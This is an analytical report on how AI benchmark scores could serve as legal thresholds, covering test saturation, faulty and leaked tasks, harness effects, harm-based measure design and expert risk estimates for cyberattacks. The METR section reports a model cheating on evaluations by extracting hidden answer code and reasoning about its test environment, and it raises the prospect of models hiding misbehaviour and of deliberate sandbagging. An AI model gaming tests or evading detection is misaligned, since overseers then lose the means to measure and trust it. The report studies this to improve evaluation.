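FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, report the scores between those dates.

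| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 12 of the tier's original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been unsolvable as written, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set.

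If a regulator had set a threshold of 50% when the benchmark launched, no model up to GPT-5.4 Pro would have reached it, but a few months later the leading models of two companies were far above it. This is a problem if the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, because it stops doing so once every new model reaches it. A threshold for a particular danger can stay valid after the benchmark saturates, and the only problem would be that the regulator couldn't set a second, higher threshold on the same test.

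It can also be hard to say when a test is saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems and scores models on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and a score of 97.6% means 40 were solved. Three models would have to solve all 41 before the rule applied. Read literally, the rule would keep a test in use after its maker had declared it saturated, unless the regulator used its discretion to lower the ceiling.

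The benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues chose are becoming outdated too. In 2025, the researchers already thought that HumanEval might be saturated and that MMLU-Pro might soon be. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Newer benchmarks are only somewhat less likely to be saturated. A study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite found saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

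Epoch AI has already helped to build a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. Astra solved two (3%). The new test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but there is no way to convert a score of 50% on Tier 4 into an equivalent score on the new test, so a regulator who switched would have to choose a new threshold.

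### Faulty and leaked questions

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and selected 500. The model reads a description of a fault in real software and changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

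Many of the hidden tests required details that the description left out. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs to additional faults that the model had no information about.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were all unsolvable and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a threshold of 85% would have looked only slightly above the frontier, but in that case no model could have reached it by solving the tasks honestly.

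Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The tasks come from public code, which developers also use for training. OpenAI probed versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given only the identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, together worth about six percentage points of the score. A regulator couldn't correct for both problems with a fixed adjustment, because models differ in how many answers they have seen.

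OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best model must have passed some of the broken tasks, because it could not have scored much above 70% if they were all impossible. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the answers, and some tests are too weak to reject an incomplete repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

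### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. To play them, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

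Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Under a rule with a threshold of 80%, the model's legal status would depend on which harness was used. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a developer could not dismiss it as an expensive laboratory result.

Harnesses can also change how models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar memory features. The gain may be smaller than this nearly fivefold difference, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold improvement, which suggests that the two scores come from different sets of games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC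 Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers, but concedes that differences between providers create "a potential parity issue".

Regulators need the standard harness to rank models, but to learn what a criminal could do, they need the best set-up a criminal could obtain, which may be closer to the adapter. However, a higher score is not always more informative. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built by researchers, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

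The scoring rule matters as well. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with a human baseline:

Level score = (human moves / model moves)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that completed every level with 12% more moves than the baseline would score about 80%, so reaching the 80% threshold does not mean solving four games in five.

METR had a harder scoring problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. It was 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR discarded those attempts, and more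 than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

If the threshold were 40 hours, a working week, whether Sol was covered would depend on how cheating was counted. None of the three treatments is clearly right for a safety rule. A model that cheats has not done the assigned task, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is close to the skill that a rule on hacking is meant to detect. METR considers none of the figures robust, and it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond its competitors. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

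### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Ulurmak and Kurban draw on Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four modes of Goodhart's law. In the regressional mode, the top scorer owes part of its lead to luck, so its ability is usually a little lower than its score suggests. In the extremal mode, a relationship breaks down outside its usual range, as when a test that predicted hacking skill among weak models fails to do so among strong ones. In the causal mode, a developer raises the score without raising the ability behind it, and in the adversarial mode, someone exploits the measure on purpose. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a suspicious score alone isn't enough to identify which mode is responsible.

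Companies want high benchmark scores because they attract customers and investors, which gives them a reason to train towards the test. Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example, though nobody has shown that it is. Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format was public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

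A company that wants to avoid legal duties has an incentive to score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between making a model worse at a test and testing a capable model badly. The second is easier with agent tests, where the result depends on the tools and instructions the tester provides.

Concern for its reputation would deter a company from doing either only if customers and regulators saw the same score. Using the ARC-AGI-3 figures, a company could advertise 99.9% and report 62.7% to a regulator, and both would be accurate. Reputation would also do little to protect a test of dangerous capabilities. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, so a low score on such a test does a company almost no harm and may even look like good safety work.

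A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use, even if its developer never intended this. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR finds Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, but that model would count as an improvement under a threshold on bad behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban urge caution about claims of this kind and want researchers to specify the conditions and scoring behind them.

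### Remedies and legal certainty

Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems that counted towards scores, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, which gives no sign that access helped.

Outsiders can't check a benchmark for errors when its questions are private. FrontierMath's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all its problems, about a year and a half after the benchmark's first version. Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee faster correction, since the audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose questions are public, also came 18 months after release. Audits are becoming easier because OpenAI and Epoch AI now use AI models to search for faulty questions.

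Secret questions reduce legal certainty because a company can't work out its model's status before the regulator runs the test. Corrections to a benchmark also reduce it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organization found faults in two problems and adjusted the scores of several models it had already tested. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, so an unchanged model just below a legal threshold could have crossed it months after release.

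Regular revision addresses saturation, but even the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose may be too slow. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September, so by the first review the test would have gone from far too hard to fairly easy. Revising more often would make planning harder for companies, since a developer could start training under one threshold and finish under another. In the EU, changing the legal thresholds would also require a delegated act.

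A set protocol for running models reduces the effect of differences between harnesses. FrontierMath's protocol limits each model to one million tokens per problem, and FrontierMath Erdős gives each model a budget of $300. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety tests every model with the same basic agent software. Unlike the other remedies, a set protocol increases legal certainty, because a company can follow it and expect the regulator to get a similar result. But developers keep finding better ways to run their models, and a protocol that isn't updated to include them will understate what the models can do.

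Independent testing makes it harder for a company to get a low score by testing badly, provided the tester is independent. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could hire its own testers, though the EU's evaluation unit is small. Companies would also have to accept that their own results were provisional until the regulator checked them.

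Legislators could recover some certainty by fixing the version of the test. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "version-locked" evaluation for research, and a law could similarly judge each model by the questions, harness and threshold in force when its training began. The developer would then know what to expect, but it would also have the whole training period to tailor the model to the test, and the questions would have more time to leak.

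## How can a risk measure be designed from the harm?

Locking the version of a test keeps its scores comparable but doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Benchmark makers often start from questions that are easy to obtain, and regulators ask later how the scores relate to harm. A regulator can instead start with the harm it wants to prevent, work out what an AI system would contribute to it, and then decide what data to collect. Political scientists and exam designers have methods for working in this order, and researchers have adapted methods from both fields for AI.

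### From a broad concept to a score

Political scientists who rate how democratic countries are must first define democracy. Some count only competitive elections, while others include social and economic equality. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides this work into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by "democracy", and the systematised concept is the explicit definition a researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring countries against that definition, and the scores are the fourth level.

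Separating the levels makes disagreements easier to settle. Someone who objects to Mexico's democracy score might think that the scoring procedure didn't follow the definition, or that the definition left out something important. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a problem of measurement. The second is about what democracy means, which better scoring can't resolve.

Wallach and colleagues apply a version of this framework to generative AI. In their main example, a team wants to measure how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The team chooses specific groups and patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals. It then writes instructions for annotators, who count the patterns in a sample of outputs. Finally, it checks whether the counts are valid and may revise the definition as a result.

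Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often turn a broad idea into a dataset without first defining the idea. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, defined a stereotype so loosely that crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. They could disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

An explicit definition also lets more people help design the measure. A hospital manager who can't read scoring code could still point out that a definition of cyber harm ignores cancelled operations.

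### Tests as arguments

Exam designers use a similar method called evidence-centred design. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) describes a test as an argument from what a student did to a claim about what the student can do. The designer decides which knowledge or skill to assess, then which behaviour would reveal it, and then which tasks would bring out that behaviour, an order set out by the psychologist Samuel Messick.

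They compare this to a court case. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after somebody stole one. This is evidence that she stole it, but a friend might have lent her a different red car. A test score can have rival explanations too. A model that solves most of the hacking exercises in a test may be able to break into a company's network, or it may have seen the answers in training. A designer who writes down the second explanation can test it, for instance with exercises written after the model's training ended.

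*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI benchmarks. Designers first state who will use the results and for what purpose. They then make five sets of choices: which capabilities to measure, which test items to write, how to instruct the model, which items to use, and how to turn responses into scores. They must describe and justify each choice and give evidence that it works. Liu and colleagues examined three language benchmarks and found that the designers described many of their choices but rarely collected such evidence.

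### A worked example: extortion

Together, these methods suggest a procedure with seven steps:

1. Name the harm and who bears it.
2. Write a scenario that leads to it.
3. Find the steps at which attackers, or AI systems acting alone, now fail.
4. Define the construct.
5. Choose indicators that someone can observe.
6. Design tasks that produce those observations.
7. Check the results against an outcome outside the test.

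Suppose a regulator is worried about AI helping criminals carry out extortion attacks on mid-sized organisations, which it defines as those with 50 to 1,000 staff. In these attacks, the criminals threaten to publish an organisation's data or keep it locked unless the organisation pays. The figures in this example are invented.

The regulator first has to decide what to count as harm. If it counts only ransom payments, an organisation that refuses to pay will appear unharmed. But a company with annual revenue of $60 million could lose about $2.3 million in sales if it cannot operate for two weeks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures harm from cyberattacks in dollars, which makes different attacks easy to compare. A dollar figure captures little of the harm to patients whose operations a hospital cancels, so the regulator might also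 count people who lose services or privacy.

Murray and colleagues build scenarios by choosing an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For example, a small criminal group with ordinary technical skills might use a commercial AI agent to break into an organisation, steal its data and demand payment. One scenario covers only a small part of the risk, and the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models nine. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) bases its scenarios on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on incident data from Google's security teams. A regulator could ask police, insurers and security firms for similar records.

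The next step in the same framework is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage is a bottleneck in this framework if it takes at least 10% of the resources the whole attack needs. Suppose the group spends 5% of its effort on choosing a victim, 20% on getting into the network, 50% on reaching the important data unnoticed, and 25% on pressing for payment. An AI system that chose the victims by itself would save at most 5% of the effort, but one that halved the work of reaching the data would save 25%. Effort can be a poor guide, though, because most attacks might fail at a stage that takes little time. Murray and colleagues put more emphasis on how likely attackers are to succeed at each stage.

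The regulator can now define the construct as how many more mid-sized organisations such a group could extort in a year with the AI system than with the tools it already had. This definition excludes help for state-sponsored hackers and harm that an agent does on its own initiative, so those risks would need separate measures. The regulator must also decide whether to assume that the group uses the model with its safeguards in place or a stolen copy without them.

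Several observable indicators follow from this definition. The regulator could compare how often people with and without the AI system reach the important data in simulated networks. It could record how often defenders stop an attack in time and how many hours of human work each attack takes, since those hours limit how many victims a group can handle. Experienced negotiators could judge whether the threat would make an organisation pay.

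How the regulator combines these indicators also matters. An average would be misleading because extortion requires every stage to succeed. A group with a 90% success rate on three stages and 0% on the fourth would average 67.5% but never receive any money. Wallach and colleagues call this aspect of a measure structural validity.

For the tasks, the regulator could build simulated organisations and randomly assign volunteers with ordinary technical skills to work with or without the AI system. The simulations should resemble the organisations the regulator wants to protect. If a third of mid-sized organisations leave their networks unmonitored at night, about a third of the simulations should too.

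An early check is to compare the results with what people already know. Professional security testers should do better than novices, and a 2026 model should help more than a 2023 one. A stronger check would use insurance claims. If the tests show that small groups can attack three times as many organisations, claims should eventually rise, unless defences improve or criminals use something else. This check could take years and still be inconclusive because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, little data exists on harm that can be linked directly to AI.

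### What a public cyber benchmark would supply

A capture-the-flag benchmark gives the regulator much less of this information:

| What the regulator wants to know | Indicator designed from the harm | Capture-the-flag benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| How much the AI system adds | Difference in success between people with and without it | Score for the model alone |
| Whether attackers could reach important data | Share of simulated organisations in which they do | Share of separate exercises solved |
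| Whether defenders would stop them | Share of attacks stopped in time | Usually nothing |
| How many victims a group could handle | Hours of human work per attack | Nothing |
| Whether victims would pay | Negotiators' judgement of the threat | Nothing |

The benchmark covers only part of the second row and doesn't properly cover the others. It is still useful for comparing the technical skills of many models, because evaluators can run it cheaply on every release. But two models could get the same score even if only one of them lets each criminal handle ten victims at once.

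### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for safety benchmarks, several of which support designing the measure from the harm. They say benchmark makers should define the harm, state whose values the definition reflects, base test scenarios on real use, and revise those scenarios with the people affected. Benchmark makers should also list the risks a test leaves out, search for unexpected ones, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems. Finally, they should justify their severity scales, report uncertainty, and record the exact versions of everything they use.

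The remaining recommendation is to weight a model's failures by how often users make each kind of request:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Yu and colleagues apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They take the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The last column below gives their results, recalculated from the refusal rates and shares they print.

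| Request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

Two of the printed results don't follow from the formula. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The paper's appendix gives the two refusal rates the other way round, which produces 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content. The main table therefore seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results.

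The error reverses the conclusion. In the printed table, failures on violence are about ten times as frequent as failures on sexual content. Depending on the correction, failures on sexual content are instead about six or ten times as frequent as failures on violence. The corrected figures also support Yu and colleagues' argument, since the two refusal rates are close but users ask for sexual content far more often. They caution that WildChat may not represent all users.

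The same researchers use a fuller version of this method in a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. It combines the quality of a model's responses with survey data on how common each problem is, a clinical severity scale and estimates of each company's share of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the benchmark's "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for Sol, mainly because the researchers put OpenAI's share of users at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. The burden estimate helps to show where better responses would reach the most teenagers, but not whether a teenager is safer with one model than with the other.

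### Rare but catastrophic requests

Frequency weighting can make the most dangerous requests look unimportant. Suppose that one request in 100 million seeks serious help with a biological weapon, and that a model gives it half the time. The estimated frequency of such help is 5 × 10⁻⁹, about 14,000 times lower than Haiku's figure for hate speech, so a regulator that ranked risks by frequency would put biological weapons far below hate speech.

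Yu and colleagues recognise that frequency isn't risk, so they also multiply by severity. But nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare requests well. If WildChat's million interactions contained no requests of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, by the rule of three. A service with a billion requests a day could then receive almost 3,000 of that kind.

Determined attackers don't behave like average users. If a model has an independent 95% chance of refusing each of a criminal's requests, the criminal has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 tries. The share of dangerous requests may also rise when a model becomes capable enough to help with them. For catastrophic misuse, a regulator would learn more from testing what a skilled and persistent attacker could obtain than from measuring average use.

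Severity estimates based on typical cases can also understate the risk from rare, very large losses. Yu and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized platform might face copyright liability of about $10,000 a year. They assume a typical court award of about $32,000, although some awards run into the millions. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, as the published range roughly suggests, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and using the average raises expected liability by the same factor.

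### Cost, delay, secrecy and disputed scenarios

Designing a measure from the harm can be expensive. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Liu and colleagues concede that documenting a benchmark and gathering evidence that it is valid could take a lot of time and money. They also worry that people will treat their framework as a checklist. Wallach and colleagues reply that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions can write them down without much extra work. That is fair for the first five steps of the procedure, which are mostly research and discussion, but most of the cost comes from building realistic tasks and checking the results.

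Delay is a more serious problem, because companies may release several new models during one trial. However, the definition of the harm doesn't depend on any particular model, so the regulator can reuse the tasks for new models and revise the scenario when attackers or defences change.

A detailed public scenario might also help criminals. The regulator could publish the harm, the construct and the general indicators while keeping the simulated organisations private. Companies would then know what the test was meant to measure, and independent reviewers could check the private tasks for mistakes.

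People may disagree about the scenario. An insurer might worry most about small criminal groups, while an intelligence agency might worry about foreign governments. A ready-made benchmark doesn't avoid this dispute, because its makers have already chosen which attacks to represent, often without saying why. Adcock and Collier argue that researchers should justify a definition by its purpose instead of claiming it is the only correct one. A regulator could follow this advice by using several scenarios and reporting the result for each.

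The procedure starts from a named harm, so it works less well for harms nobody has thought of. Regulators would still need open-ended testing and incident reports to find those.

### Checking an existing benchmark first

A regulator with a limited budget could complete the first five steps and then look for existing tests that match its indicators. Wallach and colleagues accept this reuse if someone shows that the test is valid enough for the new purpose. They also say the standard of evidence should be higher when the stakes are high.

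Benchmark developers sometimes skip this check. Stanford's HELM collection used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, to measure social bias, among other things. Liu and colleagues found no justification for this use. Their 20-question worksheet can help a regulator spot such problems from a benchmark's published documentation.

Yu and colleagues offer a similar checklist and apply it to AIR 2024. They praise the benchmark for taking its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. But it tests only single exchanges, reports refusal rates without margins of error, and relies mostly on prompts written by language models. A regulator could reasonably use it to check whether a chatbot refuses prohibited requests, but not to estimate how much help a persistent criminal could get from the model.

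For the extortion measure, the regulator could test technical skills with capture-the-flag exercises and longer attacks with an existing simulated network. It would then need new tasks only for what these tests don't cover, such as how much the AI system helps people with ordinary skills and how likely a victim would be to pay.

The regulator should also compare the cheap tests with the full measure on a small group of models. If both rank the models similarly, it could use the cheap tests for each new release and repeat the comparison every year. If not, it can drop the cheap tests before any company's legal duties depend on them. Comparing the cheap tests only with other benchmarks would be less informative. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so two could agree and both be wrong.

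## How can scores be turned into risk estimates and limits?

A regulator who wants to limit harm has to estimate how much harm goes with each test score, even if the test is well designed. Too few AI-assisted attacks have been recorded to calculate this from data, so researchers have tried expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

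### From hacking tasks to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to estimate risk from scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In their scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to employees of a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six components: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chances of success at three steps, and the damage. The study covered only one of these, the chance that a group already past the email step develops and deploys working malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

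Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which gives a rough ranking by difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with a language model that could solve that task but none harder. They asked the experts to assume that safeguards would not stop the group from using the model.

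The experts met online for a two-hour workshop, in two separate groups. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people. The table shows the final estimates, with averages calculated from the published individual answers.

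| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 25% to 30–35% with the models of late 2024, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. But all five final estimates for the hardest task fall outside that last range, with three experts giving 70% or 75% and two giving 38%.

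Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that capture-the-flag tasks were isolated puzzles, while developing real malware involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups disagreed about what the tasks show about real attacks, so adding more tasks to Cybench wouldn't settle the question. The researchers recommend measuring uplift directly, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did for biology.

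The discussions may also have widened the gap between the groups. The two remaining members of Group B gave the same final answers on each of the three hardest tasks, and one of them wrote that the discussion had changed how they judged the last task. Answers that match after a discussion are weaker evidence than matching answers reached independently. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

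### Estimating a whole scenario

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a fuller method, which estimates the harm from a complete scenario. For cyberattacks, it multiplies four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The researchers estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. Because the chances multiply, modest help at every step can make a large difference overall. An attack with five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time.

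The researchers first estimate every factor without AI, using past cases and published statistics, and ask a specialist to review the estimates. In one check, they deliberately falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, though the check involved only one reviewer.

They then match each factor to a benchmark and choose about five of its tasks, in order of difficulty, to represent levels of capability. For each level, they ask experts what value the factor would have if a model could solve that task, and all easier ones, more than 90% of the time. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again.

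A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible values for expected annual harm. A regulator could use it to estimate, for example, a 90% chance that expected annual harm exceeds $1 billion. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average year. It doesn't show how bad an exceptional year could be, and Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates risks with rare, very large losses.

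### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates by playing five invented cybersecurity specialists.

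In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best models of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but this result should be treated with caution because the benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench, don't test how well models write deceptive messages. BountyBench tests how well models find, exploit or repair 40 real software vulnerabilities.

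Estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the estimates without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the fall may be a product of the method.

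Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When all the factors were multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the simulated experts were similarly cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low.

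The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of a value with AI was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their models leave out any improvement in defences.

### A worked calculation

An invented example shows how such estimates combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 extortion attempts a year against mid-sized organisations in one country, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Without AI, the annual loss is:

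1,000 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $25 million

If a new model increases the number of successful attacks by half, the uplift is 1.5 and the annual loss is $37.5 million, of which $12.5 million is due to the model.

Now suppose that experts give a range for each of the four quantities, with a 90% chance that the true value is inside it. Suppose also that the quantities are independent and that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor (a lognormal distribution). The table shows shares of uncertainty under these assumptions, measured on a logarithmic scale.

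| Quantity | Point value | 90% range | Share of uncertainty | Range of annual loss if this quantity were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 7.5% | $3.3 million to $430 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | 7.5% | $3.3 million to $430 million |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $50,000 to $5 million | 82.5% | $13 million to $108 million |
| AI uplift | 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 | 2.5% | $3.1 million to $458 million |

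When all four quantities are uncertain, the middle estimate of the annual loss is still $37.5 million, but the 90% range runs from about $3 million to $470 million. The average is about $123 million because a few very high values raise it. Multiplying the four lowest values together, and then the four highest, would give a much wider range, from $625,000 to $2.25 billion, but all four quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

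The loss per success dominates the uncertainty because its range is by far the widest. Better data from insurers would narrow the estimate much more than a perfect test of the AI model would. In the nine published cyber models, by contrast, no single factor dominated.

If the regulator wants to know only how many times larger the model makes the loss, the other three quantities cancel out and all the uncertainty comes from the uplift. The regulator could then say that the model multiplies losses by between 1 and 2.25 without knowing what an attack costs. Relative estimates are often easier to defend than dollar totals.

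It may also be wrong to assume that the number of attempts is independent of the success rate. A higher success rate could attract more criminals, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out of their models for simplicity. If the chance of success doubled and the number of attempts doubled in response, losses would quadruple.

### Ways to set a limit

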